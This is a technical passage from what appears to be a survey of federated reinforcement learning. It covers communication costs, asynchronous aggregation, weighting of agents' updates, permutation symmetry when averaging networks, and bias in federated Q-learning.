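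The last item, the statistics used to rescale sensor readings, is easy to overlook. Robot sensors use different units, so many implementations rescale each reading by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. These statistics are in effect part of the policy. Pang and colleagues averaged networks across simulated robots with differently shaped bodies but kept each robot's statistics local. They argue that without this rescaling, a robot whose readings vary ten times less than another's tends to learn weights about ten times larger, which then dominate the average. They report that local rescaling made training faster and improved final performance.

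Averaging the statistics as well made the rescaled readings fluctuate strongly. Suppose a reading averages 0 in one home and 10 in another, with a variance of 1 in both. Averaging gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, so the rescaled readings centre on −5 in one home and +5 in the other. Pooling the readings would give a variance of 26 and centres near −1 and +1. Part of the problem is therefore that the averaging formula ignores the distance between the two means. Local statistics avoid this, but the same weights then respond differently to the same raw reading in different homes, and a newly installed robot must collect statistics before it can use the shared policy properly.

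### What a round costs in traffic

Gradients and weights cost the same to send, so one formula covers both. For a model with d weights of 4 bytes each, N agents that make U updates and synchronise every H updates move

$$2 \cdot N \cdot 4d \cdot \frac{U}{H} \ \text{bytes}$$

through the server, where the 2 counts both upload and download. With 100,000 weights, each message is 0.4 MB. If 10 agents make a million updates each and synchronise at every one, they move 8 TB through the server. If they synchronise every 1,000 updates, they move 8 GB.

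For a single robot on a home connection, upload time may matter more than the total data transferred. At 1 MB/s, the upload speed McMahan and colleagues expected of phones, a million uploads of 0.4 MB take more than four and a half days, while a thousand take under seven minutes. Tun and colleagues needed 60 rounds, and because their eight robots exchanged only actors, the whole run moved less than 0.4 GB.

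The number of local steps between rounds, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the synchronisation period, determines the traffic. There are theoretical limits on how long that period can be before learning suffers.

Some methods need much larger uploads. The *natural policy gradient* corrects the ordinary gradient with a matrix that describes how sensitive the policy is to each pair of weights. In the standard federated version, every agent uploads its matrix, which has d² entries for a policy with d weights. With 100,000 weights, each upload is 40 GB. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) presents a variant whose upload size grows in proportion to d, and reports that it reached similar rewards on simulated robots.

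Averaging also keeps downloads small, because the average of a hundred models is the same size as one model. In Hebert and colleagues' method, each agent instead keeps the other agents' networks separate and learns which ones to rely on. It uploads 1.8 MB per exchange but downloads 1.8 MB from every other agent, for a total download of 7.2 MB with 5 agents and 25.2 MB with 15.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

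Suppose four robots need 1, 1, 1 and 4 minutes to produce an update. A synchronous server receives four updates every four minutes, or one per minute, and three robots are idle most of the time. If the server instead applied each update on arrival and sent that robot straight back to work, it would receive 3.25 updates per minute. Lan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Federated Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Updates*, give the general formula. If agent i needs time $t_i$ per update and the slowest needs $t_{\max}$, then collecting K updates takes

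$$\frac{K\,t_{\max}}{N}\ \text{(synchronous)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{K}{\sum_i 1/t_i}\ \text{(asynchronous)}.$$

The synchronous and asynchronous servers receive updates at the same rate if all the agents are equally fast. The asynchronous server's advantage is largest when only a few agents are slow. With one fast robot and three slow ones, it receives only 1.75 updates per minute. If one robot never replies, the synchronous server waits forever.

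The simplest remedy is to stop waiting for slow agents. DD-PPO stopped collecting experience from them once 60% of the agents had finished, and FedProx accepts whatever partial work a slow device has done. Dropping the slowest agents is harmless if a different agent is slow each time. If the same robots are always slow, perhaps because they work in the largest homes, the shared policy learns little about large homes.

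An asynchronous server has to deal with *staleness*. While one robot works on its update, the others change the global model, so the update comes from a policy that is several versions old. As in supervised learning, the robot computed its gradient at outdated weights. In reinforcement learning, the outdated policy also chose the robot's actions, so the experience is out of date too.

AFedPG, the method of Lan, Han and colleagues, handles staleness with two changes. The server keeps a running average of the update directions it receives and moves the weights by a fixed distance η along it, so a large stale gradient cannot throw the policy far off course:

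$$d_k = (1-\alpha)\,d_{k-1} + \alpha\, g, \qquad \theta_k = \theta_{k-1} + \eta\,\frac{d_k}{\lVert d_k\rVert}.$$

The next robot then collects experience at a point slightly ahead of the current weights:

$$\tilde\theta_k = \theta_k + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}).$$

The running average combines old directions, computed behind θ_k, with a new one computed ahead of it. The distances are chosen so that the errors cancel to a first approximation. With α = 0.5, for example, the robot computes the new direction as far ahead of θ_k as the previous weights are behind it. AFedPG also adjusts α to the delay.

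Lan, Han and colleagues tested AFedPG with four and eight agents on four simulated robots, from a swimmer to a humanoid. The slowest agent took about four times as long as the fastest. For the same amount of experience, AFedPG finished well before the synchronous version on all four tasks. Asynchronous training performed poorly without the step ahead, which corrects for staleness. A3C, the asynchronous system of Mnih and colleagues, reached much lower rewards and varied more between runs.

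AFedPG's agents upload one gradient at a time, so total traffic is about the same as in the synchronous version. Lan, Han and colleagues leave open whether the method works with several local steps. AFedPG also gives slow agents less influence on the policy. In the example with four robots, the slow one supplies 8% of the updates instead of 25%. That hardly matters if all the homes are alike, but if they differ, the policy adapts mainly to the homes of the fast robots.

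As a compromise, Metelo and colleagues have the server wait until a set number of different agents have sent updates, then average the latest update from each. Agents keep training in the meantime. Those that have made more local steps get larger coefficients, which the team acknowledges favours fast machines. Compared with waiting for every agent, this buffering raised the share of finished tasks from 86.8% to 92.0% under heavy load in the 23-machine network, but made no real difference under light load.

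In another test, they discarded 30%, 50% or 80% of the uploads before they reached the server. The agents finished 76% or 77% of their tasks in every case. Metelo and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. But if losing 80% of the uploads makes no difference, either the agents send far more than they need to or the shared critic contributes little. A run without uploads would have shown which, but the test didn't include one.

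### Choosing the coefficients

Once the uploads have arrived, the server multiplies each by a coefficient $p_i$ and adds them up. FedAvg makes $p_i$ proportional to the number of examples behind the upload. In reinforcement learning, that number can depend on the policy. If every agent makes ten attempts, the best agent at balancing a pole collects the most steps because its attempts last longest, while the best agent at navigation collects the fewest because it reaches the goal soonest. Tun and colleagues avoided this by giving every agent the same number of steps, which makes the coefficients equal.

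Equal coefficients treat every agent as equally informative, and several methods try to improve on that. In Holen and colleagues' system all the agents practise the same task from different starting positions. The server computes each agent's coefficient from its reward or its loss:

$$p_i = \frac{r_i - r_{\min}}{\sum_j (r_j - r_{\min})} + \frac{1}{N} \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_i = \frac{\text{loss}_i}{\sum_j \text{loss}_j} + \frac{1}{N},$$

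where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward among the agents. The first rule favours agents that did well, on the assumption that their experience shows what works. The second favours agents with a high loss, on the assumption that they have the most to teach. The added 1/N guarantees every agent some influence.

The loss rule gave 13.8% more reward during training than adding the gradients, and the reward rule gave 2.3% more, averaged over five tasks with at least ten runs per method. Most of the 13.8% comes from one task, landing a spacecraft, where the loss rule scored 60% above the baseline. Rewards there were negative, so the team measured them from the score of the worst method, and the 60% depends on how badly that method did. Over the other four tasks, the loss rule's average gain is 2.2%.

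The coefficients in both rules add up to 2, so the server takes steps twice as large as it would with an ordinary average. When the team halved the coefficients to make them add up to 1, performance fell in most environments. At least some of the improvement over plain averaging may therefore come from the larger steps rather than from the choice of agents.

Return is a more useful signal when agents' data differ in quality than when their environments differ in difficulty. In *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents learn from fixed recordings instead of acting, and the server gives some agents' policies more weight when it averages. Removing this weighting hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. A good policy is a sign of good data when the recordings vary in quality, but when the environments vary in difficulty, it may only be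 a sign of an easy one.

Tun and colleagues built FedDIA, their method, around that second case. A robot in an empty room soon learns everything the room can teach, yet its return stays high, so coefficients based on return keep favouring it. FedDIA measures what each robot has learned since the broadcast. Robot i tests the global model in its own environment before training, which gives a return $r_i^{\text{pre}}$, and tests its own model afterwards, which gives $r_i^{\text{post}}$. The server computes an improvement score $I_i$ from the difference, counting any decline as zero, and a difficulty score $D_i$, which is high if $r_i^{\text{pre}}$ was low. It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the robots and sets

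$$s_i = I_i\,(1 + D_i), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose one robot has stopped improving ($s = 0$), a second scores 0.5 for both improvement and difficulty ($s = 0.75$), and a third improves the most and works in the hardest room ($s = 2$). Their coefficients are 10%, 20% and 70%. Difficulty alone doesn't raise a robot's coefficient, because a robot that makes no progress has $s = 0$ wherever it works. If no robot improves, the server uses equal coefficients.

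Eight robots trained in arenas of 5 by 5 metres, four without obstacles, two among 20 randomly placed pillars, and two in a fixed grid of 25 pillars. After 60 rounds, Tun and colleagues tested the global model in these three arenas and in two that no robot had trained in. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal without a collision, averaged over three training runs.

| How the server chose coefficients | Empty | Random pillars | Grid | Mixed pillars (new) | Walls with gaps (new) | Mean |
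|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No server: one robot trained alone among random pillars | 95.6 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Equal (FedAvg) | 99.2 | 73.1 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| By return | 99.9 | 64.1 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 55.6 | 57.9 |
| By each robot's growth since its previous round (FGRL) | 98.9 | 63.6 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 54.8 | 56.3 |
| By improvement and difficulty (FedDIA) | 98.5 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 59.7 | 66.8 | 75.5 |

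Choosing coefficients by return did worse than keeping them equal, and the difference was largest in the grid. With equal coefficients, FedProx scored 67.6 and a similar method that penalises changes in the policy's actions scored 66.9.

FedDIA's lead partly reflects how the team measured success. Half the robots train in the empty arena, but that arena counts for only a fifth of the mean, so any method that puts more emphasis on obstacles has an advantage. If the three training arenas count in proportion to the robots in them, the lead shrinks to 4.2 points, with FedDIA at 87.4 and FedAvg at 83.2. Across the three runs, FedAvg's result in the grid had a standard deviation of 12.9 points, nearly as large as the 13.7-point gap there.

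One robot training alone among random pillars matched FedAvg with an eighth of the experience, but it did much worse in two more realistic layouts. In a simulated warehouse it succeeded in 38.3% of attempts, against 49.4% for FedAvg and 61.6% for FedDIA, and the ranking was the same in a furnished living space. Averaging over varied environments seems to have helped most with unfamiliar obstacles.

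It is less clear that both parts of FedDIA's score matter. In a smaller test with four robots, scoring by improvement alone gave 29.6% success, difficulty alone 30.6%, and the standard combination 36.4%, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 points. Other mixtures of the two gave 22.4% to 37.2%, with no clear pattern.

Tun and colleagues also had the server pick 8 robots at random each round from a fleet of 40. FedDIA still led FedAvg, 42.0% to 33.2%, but both scored far lower than with eight robots that always took part, even though the total amount of experience was the same. One likely reason is that each robot's critic and replay memory stay on the robot, so a robot picked in one round out of five has a critic with about a fifth of the training. Sharing only the actor may therefore work less well in large fleets.

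FedDIA needs an extra test of the global model in every round, which takes about 15% of the round's time. It also relies on robots to report their improvement accurately, since a robot could inflate its own coefficient by exaggerating. Rules that limit the influence of faulty or malicious agents, such as those in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replace the weighted average itself. The choice of coefficients also comes up when the agents are copies of a language model.

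### Updating the model and sending it back

FedDIA's server uses the average as the new global model. A server that runs Adam on the pseudo-gradient, as in *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026), keeps one m and one v for the whole federation and doesn't need to send either to the agents.

Adam's default settings work poorly on the server if there are few rounds. According to *Accelerating Fair Federated Learning* (2023), the defaults give each new gradient little influence because gradients from small batches are unreliable. The default for v averages over roughly a thousand updates. In a run of 60 rounds, v is close to a plain average over the whole run, so large changes in the early rounds keep the later steps small.

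When the new model arrives, most agents replace their copies with it. Under FGRL, the growth-based method in the table, robots instead blend it into their own weights. They then start the next round with different weights, so averaging their weights after one local step is no longer equivalent to averaging their gradients.

The server's outgoing traffic also peaks when it sends the model back to all agents at once. Lan, Han and colleagues measured this with eight agents and found that the synchronous server sent all its data in bursts, while the asynchronous one sent about the same total almost evenly over time. A synchronous server therefore needs a connection fast enough for the bursts, even though that connection is idle for most of the round.

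Agents can also average without a server. In a data centre, the machines can average among themselves in one operation, as in DD-PPO. Over slower networks, each agent can average only with its neighbours, as the base stations in *FedCritic-MIMO* do. Averaging with neighbours removes the server as a bottleneck and single point of failure, but the agents continue from different weights after an exchange, because information needs several exchanges to cross the network.

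## Can independently trained agents be averaged?

Averaging is usually safe for FedAvg agents, because they restart from the same weights every round and train separately for at most H local steps at a time. It often works for agents that copy one checkpoint and train alone for a long time, with the server averaging their weights only at the end. It usually fails for agents that start from different random weights, as when two warehouses train their robots separately and later want to merge the policies. This is true even if the agents behave identically, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

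### Same behaviour, different weights

A hidden unit in a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by its input weights and adds them up. It replaces a negative sum with zero and passes the result on, multiplied by its output weight. Two such units are enough to compute f(x) = x:

$$f(x) = 1\cdot\max(0,x) - 1\cdot\max(0,-x) = x.$$

One unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. Another agent can learn the same function with the two units in the opposite order.

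| | Input weights | Output weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x |
| Agent 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | x |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The merged network outputs zero for every input, and further training doesn't repair it. The gradient for an input weight is proportional to that unit's output weight, and the gradient for an output weight is proportional to the unit's activation. The output weights and activations are now all zero, so the gradients are zero too.

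The same freedom exists in any layer of hidden units. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write it out for a network $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where σ acts on each unit separately. A permutation matrix P reorders the units, and

$$W_2P^\top \sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

This is *permutation symmetry*. A layer of m units has m! possible orders, so a robot policy with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 10¹⁷⁸ equivalent settings of its weights. Every order is equally likely under random initialization and remains so during gradient training, so two agents trained separately will almost never arrive at the same one.

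The usual measure of the damage is the *loss barrier*, the largest extra loss on the straight line between two networks:

$$B(\theta_a,\theta_b) = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b\big) - \lambda L(\theta_a) - (1-\lambda)L(\theta_b)\Big].$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are *linearly mode connected*, where a "mode" is any well-trained setting of the weights. In the two-unit example, a mix of three parts agent 1 and one part agent 2 already computes only x/4.

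Averaging unrelated networks also shrinks their weights, as Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) point out in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*. If the weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, averaging N networks divides the weight variance by N. With ten networks, a typical weight is about a third of its former size, and the signal weakens further at every layer. Their method scales the weights back up, but the resulting network still needs training before it performs well.

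### Gradients from mismatched weights

Averaging gradients doesn't avoid the problem. Each agent keeps its own weights, so there is no merged network to collapse, but it also applies gradients that the others computed at different weights. Suppose two agents both minimise ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and start at 1 and −3. Their gradients are 1 and −3, which average to −1. If both apply the average with a learning rate of 0.1, they move to 1.1 and −2.9, so the first agent moves away from the minimum.

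The gap stays at 4 because both agents always move by the same amount. Only their midpoint approaches 0. They end at 2 and −2, where their gradients cancel, and each has a loss of 2. Agent 1 started with a loss of 0.5, so collaboration made that agent worse. Weight averaging would put both agents at −1 immediately, and ordinary training would take them to 0 from there.

Gradient averaging can stop learning altogether when the agents' hidden units are in different orders. Suppose the two ReLU agents in the table have to learn 2x instead of x, from inputs spread evenly around zero. Agent 1 has to raise the weights of its first unit above 1, and agent 2 has to lower those of its first unit below −1. The directions are reversed for their second units. The agents' gradients are exact opposites, so the average is zero and both agents go on computing x, although either could have learned the task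 alone.

DD-PPO avoids this because its copies are always identical. The self-driving vehicles of Boin and colleagues do not start from the same weights. Local training between averagings would close the gap in the ½θ² example, where each agent moves towards the same minimum, but it does not make two networks put their hidden units in the same order. The server can fix this by sending every agent the same initial weights in a single download. The copies then stay equal if all agents apply the same averaged gradients with the same optimiser state.

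### Agents with a common past

McMahan and colleagues tested how much a shared initialization matters before building FedAvg on it. They trained two classifiers of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 200 units, on separate sets of 600 images. They trained each network for 240 updates, roughly the point at which it began to overfit its small dataset. They then mixed the two sets of weights in 50 proportions and measured each mixture's loss on the full training set.

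Averaging two networks produced a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, the equal mix had a significantly lower loss than the better of the two. McMahan and colleagues concluded that the same reasoning applies to FedAvg, because each round begins from a shared model. They averaged two small networks once, on easy images, so the experiment supports that step but doesn't prove that many rounds will work.

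*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives a formula for two networks that branched from a common point and then each reached a minimum. For an equal mix, the barrier is approximately

$$B \approx \tfrac18\,(\theta_2-\theta_1)^\top \bar{\mathcal H}\,(\theta_2-\theta_1),$$

where $\bar{\mathcal H}$ is the average of the two matrices of second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance between the copies quadruples the barrier. The formula neglects terms that grow with the cube of the distance, so it is only reliable for copies that are still close. For FedAvg, it gives another reason to limit the number of local steps.

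Restarting also helps each unit keep the same role across agents. Unit 17, for example, has the same weights in every copy at the start of a round, and a short round rarely gives it a different role. According to *Multi-Center Federated Learning* (2021), repeated restarts from one global model can gradually align the units' roles across agents.

A shared start can connect even networks that trained on different mixtures of tasks. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) compared networks that learned image tasks one after another with networks that learned them together, and found that the loss stayed low on the straight line between their weights. However, a shared start does not always prevent a barrier. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a sharp one between two language models trained from the same base with different objectives.

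In reinforcement learning, the outcome seems to depend on the algorithm. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three versions of a balancing task that differed only in the rotation applied to the sensor readings. The agents kept practising the old versions while learning new ones. The team saved the weights after each version and measured the return on the first version along straight lines between successive checkpoints, using 50 training runs per algorithm.

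For two variants of soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that rewards the policy for staying partly random, the return along the straight lines between checkpoints stayed close to that of the checkpoints. For DQN and DDPG it dropped sharply. Pusch and colleagues do not test why. One possible reason is that DQN and DDPG always take the action their network ranks or computes as best, so a small change in weights can switch the action completely. The SAC agents' return did fall sharply during training, but not along the straight lines between their checkpoints. The test is easier to pass in one respect than merging two branched agents, because each checkpoint is a direct continuation of the one before.

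### Matching units before averaging

If two networks differ mainly in the order of their units, one of them can be reordered before averaging. In the two-unit example, swapping agent 2's units back makes the average exact. In general, a matching method pairs the units of two networks so that the total difference between paired units is as small as possible. *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* (2020) used this approach for supervised federated learning. If the best available match for a unit is still too different, the method adds the unit to the global model as a new unit, so the model can grow.

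*Renaissance Robot* (Tan, Senanayake and Ramos, 2022) applied matching to PPO policies. For example, two simulated robot arms learned to reach targets in different quarters of their workspace. Both robots' sensors are in the same order, so the method can directly compare the input weights of units in the first hidden layer. It reorders that layer, adjusts the next layer to fit, and repeats the process layer by layer to the output.

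Tan and colleagues train the merged policy further on a new task, and report that it learned faster than either parent or a new policy. They showed the need for further training in a preliminary test, where they merged a network that recognised zeros with one that recognised ones. The merged network at first classified only some digits correctly, but its training accuracy exceeded 95% after two passes over the new data. The next best network needed at least four passes to do about as well.

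FLEET-MERGE, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, introduced, extends matching to many robots and to policies with memory. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm averages all the networks, each with its units in their current order, to get a reference network.
2. For some of the robots, it mixes the robot's reordered network with the reference in random proportions and measures the mix's error on that robot's own data.
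3. It adjusts the ordering by gradient descent to reduce this error. A strict ordering has no useful gradient, so this step uses a "soft" one, which can match a unit 70% to one partner and 30% to another.
4. It rounds the soft matching to a strict ordering and returns to step 1.

When Wang and colleagues merged networks using soft matchings without rounding them, performance fell noticeably, because blending ReLU units changes what the network computes. In a policy with memory, a layer's output also feeds back into the same layer at the next time step, so reordering its units must change both the rows and the columns of the feedback matrix.

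The main benchmark was Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of merging:

- *One-shot merging* happens once, after training. For two policies trained on the same data, matching nearly eliminated the barrier in some tasks. With five sources of data, FLEET-MERGE beat plain averaging and an earlier matching method, Git Re-Basin, whether the sources held similar or very different tasks.
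- *Repeated merging* happens during training, and the robots restart from the merged policy each time. This is FedAvg with a matching step. A single merged policy performed about as well on the 50 tasks as one trained on pooled data, and about as well as separate policies for each task.

Wang and colleagues report that FLEET-MERGE outperformed the baselines by more than 50% overall. On a second benchmark, in which robots use wrenches, hammers, spatulas and knives, performance declined gradually as merges became less frequent. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how robots share what they learn, notes the same decline. It adds that the method requires every robot to have the same network architecture and the networks' units to be aligned.

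These policies mostly learned by imitation, copying an expert's recorded actions. This is supervised learning on fixed data, so each robot can check a proposed ordering against its recordings. An agent that learns by trial and error has no expert recordings, and a poorly merged policy would also collect poor experience.

The one online reinforcement learning test was much smaller. Five agents learned CartPole with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, averaging their policies every 10 to 1,000 attempts. Performance held up across that range, and the merged policy did better than the average individual agent. But the test used plain averaging without matching, on a very easy task, and the agents had a common start after the first averaging. It therefore supports ordinary FedAvg but doesn't show whether FLEET-MERGE can combine reinforcement learners trained separately.

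Matching is unnecessary when a policy has no hidden units. A linear policy without memory computes its action as Kx, and only one matrix K produces each behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that plain averaging of such policies sometimes performed as well as training on pooled data. The entries of a Q-table also have fixed meanings, so tables line up even if the agents never communicated, although the agents' environments may differ.

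### Merging without matching

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarises evidence that linear connectivity between ordinary neural networks typically fails until their units are in matching order. A widely discussed conjecture holds that, after suitable reordering, separately trained networks usually lie in one broad region of low loss. Experiments support it mainly for wide networks, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) notes that connectivity gets worse with depth.

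Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks don't need matching before they are averaged. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts, at 16 or 32 times the usual width, and averaged each pair's weights. The table gives the accuracy lost at the midpoint, in percentage points, averaged over three merges.

| Network and images | Width | Loss without matching | Loss with matching |
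|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Simple network, clothing | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, everyday objects | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, everyday objects | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Matching helped only on digits, though the results with matching varied widely between merges on the other images.

A larger version of the two-unit example shows how averaging can work. If both agents have four units, but agent 1 uses only the first two and agent 2 only the last two, their average has input and output weights of (½, −½, ½, −½) and computes x/2, which is the right function at half the scale. Ito and colleagues show that something similar happens in wide networks whose weight matrices have low rank, meaning that each layer uses only a few of the directions available to it. The two networks then hardly interfere with each other, and the merged network acts like both of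 them running side by side. Training with weaker weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised the rank and eliminated the effect.

The change of scale is harmless for a classifier, which only needs the right answer to score highest. It would also be harmless for a DQN agent choosing its best action. But if the networks output a robot's motor torques, the average of two three-layer networks would give about a quarter of the right torque unless it was rescaled. Wider networks also require more communication, because the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width. A network 16 times as wide can need uploads up to 256 times as large.

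Another approach gives the units fixed roles before training. Bürgin and colleagues analyse networks in which some weights keep random constant values that are the same in every copy. Because a unit has the same constants in each copy, separate training runs may give it the same role, and the networks can then be merged without matching their units. Whether this works depends on the data. In image tasks, for example, fixing a unit's weight from one pixel at zero may not distinguish it from other units, because it can often get the same information from neighbouring pixels. The method succeeds when swapping two units' roles would require much larger weights, since training tends to produce small ones. Agents that can agree on such constants could also agree on initial weights, but the constants stay fixed throughout training, while the initial weights change.

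Transformers, the networks behind language models, have more ways to store the same function. In an attention layer, one can multiply one weight matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in another, so there are infinitely many equivalents besides the reorderings. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotary positional encoding, a common way of representing word order, removes much of this freedom. Whether two transformers were linearly connected after matching still depended on their positional encoding.

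In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) study networks that start from different initial weights and whose neurons are never reordered. They warn that earlier studies often confuse such networks with ones that branched from a shared model. Their algorithm moves one network towards the other a layer at a time, retraining it at each step, and finds curved paths on which the loss stays low. On one image benchmark, the highest training loss along the path was 0.006, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. A server that averages weights can't use such a path, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

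There is less evidence on sequential decision tasks. *Merging Decision Transformers* (2023) took small transformers that had learned to control different simulated robots from recordings, and merged them one layer at a time. Replacing an attention layer with the one from another robot's network reduced return little or not at all, while merging the feed-forward layers reduced it more. The attention layers may have learned similar functions, or they may have contributed little to these tasks. Because all the other layers stayed intact, the result doesn't show that whole networks could be averaged.

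## How are value functions averaged?

A Q-table has one entry for every state-action pair, so the server can average the agents' tables entry by entry without matching anything first. Much of the theory of federated reinforcement learning concerns this case, and most of that work assumes that the agents' environments are identical. A single table, Q*, which holds the returns of the best possible policy, is then correct for all the agents.

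Even so, agents that average their tables too rarely may learn no faster than one agent working alone, because of the maximum in the Q-learning target.

### Table entries and temporal-difference errors

Suppose agent i takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then updates one entry:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \eta\,\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a).$$

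The quantity δ is the *temporal-difference error*, the difference between the new target and the old forecast. If the entry is 1.0, the reward is 0.2, the best next entry is 1.5 and γ = 0.9, then the target is 1.55 and the error is 0.55. With η = 0.1, the entry rises to 1.055.

Here the table entries are the weights, and −δ takes the place of the gradient. It is not a true gradient, because the target also depends on the table. With H = 1, averaging the tables gives the same result as adding η times the average temporal-difference error to the common table.

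Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, analyse the basic algorithm, FedSynQ, which applies FedAvg to Q-tables with equal coefficients. Every agent has a simulator that it can start in any state. In each local step, the agent draws one next state for every state and action and updates that entry, taking the maximum from its own table. This setting is called synchronous because every entry is updated at every step, regardless of whether a server waits for the agents. The server averages the tables every H steps, and the algorithm returns the last average after T steps, or T/H rounds.

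### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose a robot can take two actions at a fork, both worth 0, and each agent independently estimates each action's value as +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger of an agent's two estimates is −1 only if both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time. The larger estimate therefore averages ¾ − ¼ = 0.5, although the correct value is 0.

If two agents average their estimates first, each action's average is 1 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and −1 a quarter of the time. The larger of the two averages is 1 with probability 7/16 and −1 with probability 1/16, so its mean is 6/16 = 0.375. The difference grows with more agents.

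| Agents | Mean of the agents' own maxima | Maximum after averaging the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.056 |

The error spreads through the table because Q-learning copies the maximum into the entry for the step before the fork. On average, each agent's target for that entry is too high by 0.5γ. The agents' random errors partly cancel when the server averages their tables, but this error has the same sign in all of them, so averaging doesn't remove it. The inflated entry then raises the targets one step further back.

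With H = 1, the server averages the estimates at the fork before any agent takes the maximum over them. With H = 2, an agent can update those estimates in its first local step and take the maximum of its own noisy values in the second. The resulting bias arises even though all the agents have the same optimum, unlike client drift caused by different optima.

The bias depends on the actions having nearly equal values. If the second action were worth 10, its estimate would be 9 or 11, always larger than the other action's, so the maximum would average exactly 10.

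### Evaluating a fixed policy

*Policy evaluation* means learning the value function V of a fixed policy. The target is r + γV(s′), which contains no maximum. If the policy picks each action half the time at the fork, each agent estimates its value there as the mean of the two action estimates, which is correct on average.

To estimate a fixed policy's value function, agents need to average their estimates only once, at the end. Liu and Olshevsky showed this in *Distributed TD(0) with Almost No Communication* (2023) for agents that draw their states independently. Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky extended the result in *One-Shot Averaging for Distributed TD(λ) Under Markov Sampling* (2024) to agents that each follow one path through the environment, where every state depends on the one before. Both papers use linear function approximation, which replaces a table of values with the estimate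 V(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ. The features φ(s), such as distance to the goal, are fixed, and the agent learns only the weights θ.

Because the agents never communicate during training, their errors are independent, and the expected squared error of the average splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_i-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(\mathbb{E}\theta_i-\theta^*\big)^\top\big(\mathbb{E}\theta_j-\theta^*\big).$$

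The left-hand sum is one agent's expected squared error divided by N. The right-hand sum contains only the bias, the amount by which an agent is wrong on average, which averaging does not reduce. Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky prove that, ignoring logarithms, one agent's squared error falls like 1/T and the bias term falls like 1/T². With enough steps, the bias is negligible and N agents learn N times as fast as one. With 100 agents and 50 steps each, the bias could still be the larger term.

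The theorem requires a shared environment, a shared policy that keeps returning to every state, features that don't duplicate one another, and a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. It does not require a common starting point.

### Where the linear speedup comes from

With a maximum in the target, the agents have to average during training. In *Federated Reinforcement Learning: Linear Speedup Under Markovian Sampling*, Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues (2022) proved the first linear speedup for Q-learning agents that follow continuous paths and make several local updates per round. For a small enough η and a large enough T, the expected squared error of the worst entry is at most

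$$\frac{C_1}{\eta}\,c^{\,T} \;+\; C_2\,\frac{\eta\,\tau^2}{N} \;+\; C_3\,(H-1)\,\eta^2\,\tau.$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $(C_1/\eta)\,c^T$ | Error left over from the starting table. The factor c is slightly below 1, so this disappears exponentially, and sooner if η is large. |
| $C_2\,\eta\tau^2/N$ | Noise from random experience, which averaging divides by N. The factor τ grows like log(1/η) and accounts for the similarity of consecutive states. |
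| $C_3\,(H-1)\,\eta^2\tau$ | The cost of local steps. It is zero if H = 1. More agents don't reduce it, but a small η does. |

The speedup comes from a larger learning rate. The noise is proportional to η/N, so N agents can use a rate N times as large as one agent can without adding noise, and the starting error shrinks N times as fast. The last term, the error from local steps, limits H. With η close to 1/T and H = T/N, the noise and this error are both about 1/(NT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten agents making a million updates each could get by with averaging only ten times.

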